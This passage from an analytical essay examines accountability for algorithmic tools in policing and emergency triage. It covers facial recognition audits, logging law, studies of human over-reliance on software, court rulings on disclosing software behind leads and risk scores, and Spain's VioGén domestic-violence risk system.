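The ICO audited five other sets of records and policies by consent. Its *Facial recognition in policing* (August 2026) lists record-keeping among the problems needing urgent attention. Police did not always keep clear records of what personal information they used, where it came from and who received it. Compliance was generally better for live facial recognition than for searches of stored images, although live use attracts most of the public debate.

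The ICO made 107 recommendations to the five forces, which accepted 93 fully and 14 in part, according to Biometric Update. Greater Manchester Police received a "limited" rating for retrospective searches because it had no policy for using the Police National Database and had not defined responsibilities. The ICO also told Leicestershire Police to document its use of the database.

A sixth audit, of the Metropolitan Police, followed in November 2026. The ICO rated the force "reasonable" overall but made 18 recommendations on retrospective searches, three of them urgent. It could not confirm that investigators were deleting search images on time, and the force's data protection officer appeared "detached" from the oversight of these searches. Such ratings describe whether suitable data protection procedures exist, not how many matches were right or how many arrests had other evidence behind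 them.

Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, points out that many of the ICO's demands were already legal requirements. In *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards*, he calls for facial recognition to be a standing agenda item for the boards that oversee police forces. HMICFRS puts more weight on gaps in the law, because no single statute covers police use of the technology. Both can be right, but a new statute will achieve little if forces treat its record-keeping rules as they have treated the 1% audit.

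### What the law requires police to log

British law no longer requires police systems to log why someone consulted or disclosed personal data. Section 62 of the Data Protection Act 2018 originally required them to record this justification, along with the date, the time and, where possible, the person's identity. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the justification requirement and kept the rest. The government argued that an officer misusing a database was unlikely to enter the true reason, so the entry did little to expose misconduct and took up police time.

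Dishonest officers can give false reasons for a search, but most bad searches are probably honest mistakes. A stated reason lets an auditor see that an officer searched for a witness as if he were a suspect, or used a serious power for a trivial offence. Even a false reason is useful if it includes a crime number that the auditor can look up. The change does not stop a force from requiring a reason for facial searches as a matter of policy, and a crime number takes a few seconds to enter.

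Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, though this requirement does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. For facial recognition, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. When police use the technology on stored images, Article 26 also requires them to document each use in the case file.

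This minimum covers much less than the table above. It leaves out the other candidates, what the operator saw and why the operator accepted the match. Police have to keep the logs for only six months unless another law sets a different period, and a criminal trial may start later than that. Only the general duty to record events applies to an emergency call queue, so the supplier has considerable freedom to decide what counts as an event.

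### Checks that did not catch the error

A complete log may show that an officer approved a facial recognition match but not whether the officer actually examined it. In principle, a match leads to an arrest only after someone has compared the faces and someone has found corroborating evidence.

The inspectors found that investigators sometimes skipped the second step. In a small number of cases, they said, officers relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action" (quoted by LBC). The published accounts do not give the number of files the inspectors read, so nobody can use these cases to estimate how often this happened across 300,000 searches.

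In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the Police National Database, nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year, and about a third were wrong or unsure about the legal status of a match. Only 13% of eligible users responded, and if the keener ones were more likely to reply, the true figures are worse. Existing training is aimed mostly at people who operate the database, rather than the investigators who receive the matches and make the arrests. Less experienced investigators request more of the searches, according to Biometric Update, and they understand the technology's limits least.

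The comparison of faces can fail as well. In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, Choudhury's solicitor, Gould (2026), writes that the officers who first reviewed the match seem to have noticed only that Choudhury and the man in the picture both looked Asian. Choudhury spent almost ten hours in custody. When other officers came to interview him and saw him in person, they quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture. Gould is putting one side of the case, but if the account is right, the photograph was enough to clear Choudhury without an explanation of the algorithm.

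Comparing unfamiliar faces is harder than most people expect. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people lists of candidates that software had picked from a passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult targets. The software makes the task difficult because it fills the list with the strangers who look most like the target. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, perhaps because officers seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong. Specially trained facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points.

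### The Copenhagen trial

Staff can also ignore software when it is right. Evidence for this comes from a Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg et al., 2021). The software processed 169,049 calls in 2018 and 2019 and suspected a cardiac arrest in 5,242. Dispatchers saw an alert for a random half of these 5,242 calls and no alert for the rest.

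| | Alert shown | No alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected calls | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference of 2.6 percentage points was not statistically significant. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about two points worse to seven points better, so the trial does not rule out a benefit from the alerts. Dispatchers already recognised most of these cases unaided, which left little room for improvement.

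The software alone detected 85.0% of all confirmed cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers without alerts. Most of this advantage disappeared when dispatchers had to act on the alerts. Dispatchers who saw the alert still failed to recognise 22 cardiac arrests that the software had flagged.

A likely reason is that only about one alert in eight was for a confirmed cardiac arrest, so a dispatcher who learned this would reasonably trust the caller's description over the alert. The alerts also gave no reasons, so dispatchers had no quick way to tell which ones were correct.

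The software from the trial is now old, and newer speech recognition would probably do better. In Stockholm, Byrsell and colleagues later found that a similar model recognised cardiac arrests in recorded calls faster than dispatchers had, but they could not test with recordings whether dispatchers would have believed it. The later Swedish ambulance trial had a somewhat more encouraging result, perhaps because its dispatchers had to choose between patients anyway and saw the marking as they did so.

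### Whether explanations help reviewers

Experiments so far offer limited support for the idea that giving reviewers an explanation helps them spot a bad result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding explanations made no significant difference.

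The most relevant experiment is in medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when heat maps showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

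The researchers then used deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which should have revealed the bias, but most clinicians apparently did not notice it. A police officer looking at a heat map of a face has no more reason than these clinicians to notice that a model is biased.

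Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers if the AI also drew its route, since following a line is much quicker than solving the maze. In easy mazes, drawing the route made no difference because people could check the answer without it.

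A counsellor can more readily check a sentence quoted from the texter's message than an attribution score of +0.325 for the word "safe", which they have no way to check against anything. For a facial match, the equivalent of the quoted sentence might be the two photographs side by side at the same size, with a note that the suspect has a scar above the left eye, which the officer can look for.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reduced over-reliance on AI by making people think before accepting its answer, for instance by having them decide first and see its suggestion afterwards. This worked better than adding explanations. Participants liked these designs least, so an organisation that chooses software by staff satisfaction may well pick a version that leads staff to catch fewer errors.

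### What a reviewer needs

Careful review of each search would take less staff time than it might seem. If trained examiners spent ten minutes on each of the 300,000 annual searches, the work would take 50,000 hours a year, or roughly 30 full-time staff for the whole country. Many searches return nobody worth examining, so the actual total would be lower. A dispatcher on an emergency call has only seconds, so the organisation would do better to reduce false alerts than to ask for more careful review.

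The reviewer of a facial match needs the original image and the full list of candidates, and should compare the faces before seeing the scores. Before an arrest, someone also has to corroborate the match, for example with evidence that the suspect was in the same town on the day of the crime. A second officer's agreement that the photographs look alike does not count as corroboration, because it only rechecks the resemblance.

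Adding a second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Two people who each wrongly accept half of the false matches would together accept only a quarter if their errors were independent. In practice, the same close lookalikes will tend to fool both, and a second officer who sees the first one's approval has a reason not to look hard. The AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a facial recognition match before anyone acts on it. It also allows EU or national law to waive this requirement for police where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so the safeguard may be missing in cases where people can lose their liberty.

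Reviewers must also have the authority to overrule the software, and some protection when they do. A call handler who lowers a "high" domestic abuse score will be blamed if the caller is then attacked, while one who leaves a wrong "high" in place risks very little. Staff should give a short written reason whether they accept or overrule a score, because requiring one only when they overrule it makes accepting less work and adds to the pressure to agree.

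An organisation can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by giving them cases it already knows are wrong. A police force could mix false matches made from volunteers' photographs into the reviewers' ordinary work, and withdraw them before anyone acted on them. If reviewers rejected 48 out of 60, the force could estimate that they catch about 80% of false matches, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 88%. It could then tell reviewers which ones they missed, which is feedback they don't get in daily practice.

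On a crisis line, nobody can review the whole queue order before it takes effect, because reading ten people's messages might take as long as starting to help one of them. A supervisor could instead read the messages of anyone who has waited more than 15 minutes, whatever their score, and move them up the queue if the model's score seems too low. This review could help them because they would still be waiting.

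## Disclosure and evidence in court

British police treat a facial recognition match as a lead, not as evidence of guilt. According to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the investigating officer who receives a match compares the photographs again and considers all the available evidence. If the case goes to trial, the prosecution should be able to prove it with other evidence, such as a fingerprint or the location of the suspect's phone.

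This rule makes it much easier to accept a system that nobody can fully explain. Police have long acted on anonymous phone calls, and a jury can convict someone on a fingerprint without knowing who called or why. Similarly, if the corroboration is independent, the conviction doesn't rest on how a neural network measured a face, so nobody has to explain the measurement to the jury.

But the rule gives less protection against wrongful arrest. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data to Decide Who Gets Pulled Over* mentions a man in Florida who spent 83 days in jail after police relied on an incorrect match. He lost his job and his car, and his family became homeless.

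### One offender among twenty candidates

Suppose police search for the man in a CCTV still among 19 million custody photographs, about the number in the Police National Database. The software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons (an invented rate). The expected number of false candidates is

$$19{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 19$$

If the offender is in the database and the software finds him, he is one of about 20 candidates. With nothing else to distinguish them, each has a 5% chance of being the offender. If there is a 50% chance that the offender is in the database, each candidate's chance falls to about 2.5%. Yet a prosecutor could truthfully tell a jury that the software wrongly matches only one pair of people in a million.

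In practice the candidates' scores differ, and a man who scores far above the rest is a stronger suspect. Police still need evidence that would be unlikely to fit him if he were innocent. Bayes' rule gives its effect:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if he is the offender})}{P(\text{evidence if he is an innocent candidate})}$$

If the offender is in the database, the odds for any one candidate start at 1 to 19. Police then find that one candidate's phone was beside the shop during the robbery. The offender's phone would certainly have been there, but only one innocent candidate in 1,000 would have had a phone there (these probabilities are also invented). The odds that this candidate is the offender rise to 1,000 to 19, a probability of 98%.

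Now suppose police have no phone data. They put the candidate's photograph among five others and ask the shop assistant to pick out the robber. If the candidate is the robber, she would choose him 80% of the time. She might choose an innocent suspect 5% of the time if police had found him in a way unrelated to his looks. But the software selected this man because he looks like the robber, so she would choose him 60% of the time even if he were innocent. Her choice therefore raises the probability that he is the robber from 5% to only about 7%. If police had found him in a way unrelated to his looks, her choice would have raised it to 46%.

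Even if the assistant is honest, careful and completely certain, her choice adds little evidence, because she and the software are responding to the same resemblance.

Police can also find a coincidental match by working through the whole list. If they check all 19 innocent candidates for something true of one innocent person in 20, such as owning the same make of jacket, there is a 62% chance that it will fit at least one of them. The case file should therefore record how many candidates the police investigated and what they found about each.

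### Leads that never reach the case file

A defendant can make these arguments only if he knows that software produced the lead. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits and Pulling Them Over* revealed that US Border Patrol's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams analyse financial activity and other data, then send tips to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

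One of those drivers was Kyle Olson, whom the Montana Highway Patrol stopped in May 2026. The official reason was an obstructed number plate, but a Border Patrol analyst had told a sergeant about Olson's criminal history and about financial patterns that the analyst associated with drug trafficking. The police charged Olson with driving under the influence, and later with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute. According to The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*, he was taking cannabis products home to Wisconsin from his job at a licensed farm in California.

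It is unclear how much software contributed to the choice of Olson. Customs and Border Protection, the parent agency, refused to describe its methods or data sources, citing operational security. But its broader programme does use an algorithm. PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025), an Associated Press investigation, found that software flags vehicles by where they came from, where they were going and which route they took. Police then stop some of these drivers for minor offences such as speeding or tinted windows, without telling them about the flag, according to the Latin Times's summary of the investigation.

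In what Gizmodo calls "parallel construction", investigators build a second, ordinary-looking trail to hide how a case began. American law makes this easy because, since *Whren v. United States* (1996), a traffic stop has generally been lawful if the officer saw a traffic offence, whatever the officer's motive. The prosecution can therefore defend the stop without mentioning the tip that prompted it.

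Olson found out because the prosecution gave him a document about the tip during discovery, when each side hands over material before trial, according to Cushing (2026), in *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units To Find Drivers To Pull Over*. Drivers whom police release have no such procedure. In September 2025, an officer stopped Grace Knowles on her way from New Orleans to Florida, saying that she had stayed in the left lane too long. She told Stanley (2026), in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns “Suspicious”*, that the officer later admitted that a scan of her plate had revealed "suspicious travel patterns". She said he had also doubted that she had been in New Orleans because he could see no camera records of her there, but she had a pamphlet from a whiskey museum as proof.

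Successful stops reveal very little about how often Border Patrol's tips to police are wrong. When an interviewer told Joseph Cox, the reporter who broke the Olson story, that the tip had worked, he called this "an absolutely fair criticism", according to WVIA's *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security* (2026). But suppose Border Patrol sends 1,000 tips and police find drugs in 50 of the cars (invented numbers). Judges would see only the 50 cases in which the tip seemed right, because the other 950 drivers would never appear in court.

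A sensible rule would require police to record every outside tip that led to a stop, and require prosecutors to disclose it even if the officer also saw a traffic offence. If disclosing the details would endanger an investigation, a judge could read them in private and decide what the defence may see.

### *State v. Loomis* and secret risk scores

Sometimes a defendant knows about a score but cannot find out how the software calculated it. The best-known ruling is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, the proprietary tool that Rudin criticised. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge referred to them when sentencing him to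 six years in prison.

Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company kept its method secret. The court rejected this argument, reasoning that he could check the public records and questionnaire answers behind the scores, and that the judge had independent reasons for the sentence. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required each report to warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that studies have raised concerns about racial bias.

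These safeguards are weak. Loomis could have found a wrongly recorded arrest by checking the inputs, but he couldn't have told whether the tool gave his age too much weight. The warnings don't help much either, because a judge who reads that the tool may overrate minority defendants still doesn't know whether this defendant's score is too high, or by how much.

The ruling is also narrow. It concerns sentencing in one state after a guilty plea and relies on the judge having other reasons for the sentence, so it would be a poor precedent for using a secret score to prove who committed a crime.

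### From DNA software to facial recognition

New Jersey's courts have gone further in giving defendants access. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), the prosecution's expert used software called TrueAllele to link the defendant's DNA to a murder. Such programs estimate how much more likely the results from a mixed DNA sample would be if it included a particular person's DNA than if it didn't. The defence wanted the source code, the program's human-written instructions, to test the software's reliability before the trial.

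In *Pickett*, the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court ordered access under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. A defendant must show a "particularized need" for proprietary information. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis (including any expert support), how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's intellectual property, and any other relevant factors. But *Pickett* dealt with software whose results the prosecution wanted to present to a jury, so it left unclear whether defendants could get similar access when police had used software only to generate a lead.

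The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division addressed disclosure in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). In November 2019, a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950 and struck an employee with a pistol. Detectives sent a still from the security footage to a state intelligence centre, which found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York police, where a detective chose another still and named Arteaga as a "possible match".

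The detectives put Arteaga's photograph among five others, and the employee and the shop's manager each picked him. The employee made the choice three weeks after the robbery and took more than two minutes to decide. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use of facial recognition technology* (2024) reports that police had little other evidence and that Arteaga said he had never been to New Jersey.

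The trial judge refused most of Arteaga's requests for information, reasoning that the software had merely supplied a photograph and that the witnesses had supplied the grounds for arrest. The appeal court disagreed, saying that if the match was a mistake, the photographs "would leave the witness with no actual perpetrator to choose". Information about the software could help Arteaga challenge the witnesses and the investigation, or point to another suspect. The court ordered the State to provide all 13 items on a list, including two that the State had already supplied.

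One of those items was a description of the database, which matters because the first search, of the state centre's database, did not find Arteaga. That is some evidence that the New York match was wrong, but only if the state centre's database contained a photograph of him.

The court did not exclude the witnesses' identifications. It regarded the reason for showing a witness someone's photograph as irrelevant to whether the procedure was fair, and left the defence to argue about the software at trial. Treating that reason as irrelevant is the ruling's main weakness, because even a perfectly run procedure can't make a witness good at telling the robber from a stranger whom software selected for looking like him.

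### *State v. Miles*

The leading ruling is now *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), which Justice Fasciale wrote for a unanimous New Jersey Supreme Court. In June 2021 someone shot a man dead in Jersey City. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched footage recorded two blocks away, recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy" and gave police an Instagram username. Police ran a search using the account's profile photograph and recorded a "positive match" for Tybear Miles.

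Miles came eighth out of ten in one search, but in another, five photographs of him took the first five places. The prosecution could not readily establish where the searches had come from, because the State Police had no record of any request in the case.

Prosecutors argued that the software was irrelevant because they would not use it at trial and the informant's tip would have led them to Miles anyway. They had a reasonable point about his identity. Miles's sister and former girlfriend recognised him in footage from about 90 minutes before the shooting, and both knew him well, so their evidence doesn't carry the risk of a stranger choosing a lookalike. But recognising him in that footage may do little to establish that he committed the shooting. No witness identified him as the shooter, and a passer-by had given police a note saying that the shooter's surname was Collins.

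The court upheld the order to disclose which software police used and how they used it, but reversed the order to hand over the software's source code. It rejected a "rigid thirteen-item checklist", but said basic information of this kind would usually be the minimum for a fair trial. The table compares the two rulings.

| Material | *Arteaga* | *Miles* |
|---|---|---|
| Software name, maker and version | Disclose | Disclose |
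| Original and edited search photographs | Disclose | Disclose |
| Candidates and their scores | Already supplied | Partly supplied |
| Analyst's report and qualifications | Disclose | Disclose |
| Performance and error rates | Disclose | Disclose key measures, including public documents |
| Source code | Disclose | Only if the defence later shows a need |

It is sensible for the State to disclose the basic facts before the code. Miles's lawyers can use his rank of eighth without any knowledge of the code, and his counsel told the court that he did not know how helpful the code would be. A defendant may need the code to prove that he needs it, but the basic facts give a defence expert a basis for a specific request.

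The process is slow, however. The ruling came five years after the shooting, and by then the State had given Miles only four pages about the searches. The court also left open what a judge should do if the State cannot produce the rest. If the penalty is only a warning to the jury, a police force loses little by keeping poor records. A stronger remedy would be to exclude identifications from searches the police cannot document.

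*Miles* binds only New Jersey's courts and rests on the rights of criminal defendants. Lesley (2026), in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure. What About the Rest of Us?*, welcomes the ruling but asks what protects everyone else. Elsewhere, defendants may not learn that police ran a facial recognition search. Biometric Update's *Fight over disclosure of FRT used by NJ cops heads to state supreme court* cites a Washington Post finding that police have obscured their use of the technology.

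In England and Wales, the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires prosecutors to disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence. A list on which someone else scored higher than the defendant should usually qualify. But prosecutors can't disclose a list that the investigator never received or the force did not keep.

### What source code reveals about a learned model

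Companies have a real interest in secrecy, since a competitor could copy code that took years to write. In *Miles*, New Jersey's association of police chiefs (NJSACOP, 2025) argued against releasing code for software that had played only a minimal role and would not feature at trial. But a protective order can reduce much of the commercial risk by limiting access to one named expert on a computer without an internet connection, and a judge can punish a breach. In *Arteaga*, the State argued only that the defence should obtain the material itself, by subpoena, and never claimed that trade secrecy prevented disclosure.

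The value of source code depends on the type of software. People write the rules a DNA program uses to interpret a sample, so an expert may find a mistake by reading the code. In 2016 a federal judge let a defence expert examine New York City's own DNA program, and the expert reported that it discarded some data without notifying users.

A face matcher's results depend largely on numbers learned during training. The code mainly tells the computer to multiply those numbers and compare the results. Two versions trained on different photographs could have identical code, yet one might rate an innocent man's similarity to the offender at 0.71 and the other at 0.52. An expert who read the code could find a fault in how the software crops or brightens images, but could not learn why it rated this man as similar to the offender.

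Arteaga also asked for the facial points the software measures and the weight of each. This request suits older software, but the supplier of a modern neural network could truthfully answer that no such list exists. His expert made a better request by asking for the model itself, its training data and its performance on relevant groups and images.

Often, a working copy of the system is the most useful thing for the defence to obtain. To test a face recognition match, a defence expert could photograph 200 volunteers, blur the photographs to resemble the CCTV still, and search for them in the same database with the volunteers' own pictures left out. If 60 of the 200 searches (an invented result) returned a stranger with a score as high as the defendant's, the jury would learn far more from this than from an argument about code. The company could keep the code and model weights secret, because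 the expert needs only the scores. Police could run the searches under supervision so that the expert never sees other people's faces from the database.

Legal aid would have to pay for such tests, and repeating them for every defendant would be wasteful. An independent laboratory could test each version once on images of different quality. Defence experts would then need to examine only what was unusual about their own case.

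### *Bridges* and the duty to check for bias

Even the police may not know enough about their supplier's software. *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020) began when Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected to the force's live facial recognition. The force had used it near him on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition the following March.

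The Court of Appeal found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, that the force's data protection assessment was deficient, and that the force had not taken reasonable steps to check the software for racial or sex bias. That check was part of the force's legal duty, as a British public body, to consider how its work affects equality. The supplier would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons. The court thought this might be understandable, but that it did not relieve the force of its duty. Figures on false alerts could not settle whether the software was biased, because the force had deleted the data of people who passed the cameras without setting off an alert.

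Under *Bridges*, a police force cannot use a supplier's secrecy as an excuse for not testing facial recognition software. The case concerned a public body's duties rather than a criminal trial, and the court did not find that the software was biased. A defendant cannot use the ruling to have a match automatically excluded.

Forces can meet this duty without seeing the training data. According to the government guide, the National Physical Laboratory later tested the live software used by South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police. The laboratory found settings at which accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount by age, gender or ethnicity. At those settings, the software had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 10,000 images, the chance of a false alert for someone not on it was at most one in 6,000.

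### *Ligue des droits humains* and self-learning systems

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a stricter approach to opaque systems in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022, case C-817/19). A Belgian human rights organisation had challenged a law that lets authorities collect airline booking data and search it for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The EU directive behind that law allows them to compare passengers against "pre-determined" criteria. According to figures before the court, human reviewers rejected at least five in six automated matches in 2018 and 2019.

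The court held that requiring "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that if nobody can work out why a program flagged someone, that person may lose the right to an effective remedy, a real chance to challenge the decision in court. When a passenger goes to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them. The passenger must be able to do so too, except where state security is at risk.

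It is unclear how far the ruling extends. Most learned models in use change only when an engineer trains, tests and installs a new version. Such a model arguably passes the test of human review, but a passenger might find its results as hard to understand as those of a model that changes itself, so it could still fail on the court's reasoning about remedies. Because the ruling interprets a directive on airline data that contains the word "pre-determined", it is not a general ban on learned models in policing, though a suspect could rely on its reasoning about remedies in other cases involving EU law.

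### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

American federal courts have no special rule for the output of machine-learning models. Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party authenticate a result by describing the process behind it and showing that the process is accurate. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses an official memo from October 2025, which raised the criticism that this wording confuses whether evidence is genuine with whether it is reliable. According to the memo, repealing the rule could cause trouble for simpler machine evidence.

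The UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* gives a draft Federal Rule of Evidence on the reliability of machine output offered without an expert witness. If the output would count as expert evidence coming from a person, it would have to meet the standards for expert testimony, which require sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The draft exempts basic scientific instruments. The rule would stop a party from avoiding scrutiny by submitting a printout instead of calling an expert who could be questioned.

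Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026), and critics called the draft overbroad or premature. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect. The committee that oversees the Advisory Committee sent the proposal back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported plans for a conference with technical experts on 15 October.

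Rule 707 would have limited effect on police ranking systems even if adopted. It covers evidence that a party offers in court, so it would not apply to a facial recognition match or a Border Patrol tip that prosecutors never mention. Disclosure rulings such as *Miles* matter much more for leads like these. The federal rules of evidence also mostly don't apply to sentencing or to applications for arrest warrants, so Rule 707 would not have helped someone in Loomis's position.

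### The English presumption that computers work

Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the requirement, partly because it was burdensome for ordinary records. English courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

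In the Post Office scandal, faulty accounting software called Horizon reported money missing from local branches, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in them. Defendants needed evidence of faults to rebut the presumption that the computer was working properly, but the Post Office and its supplier held most of that evidence and failed to disclose much of it. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

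Its likely replacement would have to distinguish between types of software, because it would be unreasonable to require an expert to verify the time on every text message. A better rule would require more evidence from the prosecution when software produces a judgement, such as a similarity score, or when the defence raises a specific doubt. Before relying on a score, the prosecution might have to provide the software's error rate for similar images and a log of its known faults.

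The presumption that a computer was working properly is also easy to misapply to a learned model. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Police National Database, the software sometimes returned the wrong people without malfunctioning. A court could therefore be right to presume that a computer was working as designed and still have little reason to believe that it had found the right person.

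## Answering to victims, callers and the public

A defendant can ask a judge to order the police to hand over their records, but someone harmed because software ranked them too low usually has no trial at which to ask. They may never learn that they were ranked. For example, a burglary victim gets a letter saying that the police have closed her case, and a texter who gives up after 40 minutes probably assumes that the line was busy.

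Software from the Danish company Corti has listened to medical emergency calls in Seattle for more than two years without residents' knowledge, according to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026). It helps dispatchers decide which callers do not need a rapid response. Since December 2023 it has prompted them to send some callers to a nurse line, The Next Web reports. The fire department's medical director said such referrals had risen by 50%, which a spokesperson later corrected to 32%. No independent party has verified either figure, and neither measures how many of those callers needed an ambulance. A caller whose condition worsened could complain about the nurse or the dispatcher, but would not know to ask whether software had prompted the referral.

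### How VioGén scores victims

The largest system that ranks victims is probably VioGén, which Spain's Interior Ministry launched in 2007. It estimates the risk that a man will attack his current or former partner again, and police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025, it had covered more than 831,500 women in over 7.1 million assessments, according to the ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025*.

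When a woman reports an attack, officers answer a list of questions about the case, such as whether the man used a weapon and whether his threats have escalated in the past six months. The software adds up a weight for each answer and compares the total with fixed cut-offs. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, gives the cut-offs for an earlier version:

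| Total | Risk level |
|---|---|
| Up to 9.353 | Not appreciated (negligible) |
| Up to 21.886 | Low |
| Up to 34.715 | Medium |
| Up to 45.284 | High |
| Above 45.284 | Extreme |

The level determines the protection, from follow-up calls at the bottom to a 24-hour guard at the top.

VioGén's scoring is simple enough to explain, much like that of Kent's EBIT. But a psychologist who has run VioGén from its early stages declined to disclose the exact formula, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*. A woman who scored 21 was less than one point short of the medium level, and could not have worked out which answer would have made up the difference.

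The weights also explain only part of a woman's rating. The designers wanted few women in danger to be placed at the lowest level, but they also wanted the number of women at each level to fit the resources available to protect them. Some women may therefore have received a low rating partly because Spain had too few officers.

A 2017 study by VioGén's own team put its AUC between 0.658 and 0.8, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. The criminologist Juanjo Medina told AlgorithmWatch that VioGén was among the best tools available. Eticas objects that most studies of VioGén come from people who helped develop it or work for the ministry or the police.

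### How often officers change the score

Officers may raise the risk level the software assigns to a woman but not lower it. They accept the assigned level about 95% of the time, officials said in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure may be old, since Eticas and AlgorithmWatch trace it to a 2014 study.

The 95% acceptance rate is weaker evidence than it looks for Eticas's conclusion that officers are handing their judgement over to the software, though the conclusion may be right. Officers can't lower a risk level they think is too high, so those cases count as acceptance. Officers who judged every case carefully would also agree with a good score most of the time. The ministry could test whether officers are deferring to the software by having some of them record their own rating before they see its rating. If officers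 rated 12% of women higher than the software did, but raised only 5% when they saw its rating first (invented numbers), seeing the rating would be preventing more than half of the increases they would otherwise make.

Raising one woman's level also takes police time from other victims, because she gets extra patrols. In some provinces, one officer looks after more than 100 victims, according to a police union.

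### Killings after low scores

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police sent her home without further protection. A few days later she won a restraining order, which her husband largely ignored, according to family and friends. Her brother-in-law said he asked her lawyer for help and was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband killed her seven weeks after she reported him.

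The police have not released Hemid's assessment, so her family cannot tell whether the officer answered a question wrongly or the formula's weights were wrong for her case. Some of the likely causes are unrelated to the formula. Neighbours who had heard her screams told The New York Times that the police never interviewed them, and according to a police report, Hemid was tired and wanted to go home.

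A low risk rating can also influence people who had no part in producing it. In 2016 a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing VioGén's "negligible" rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later.

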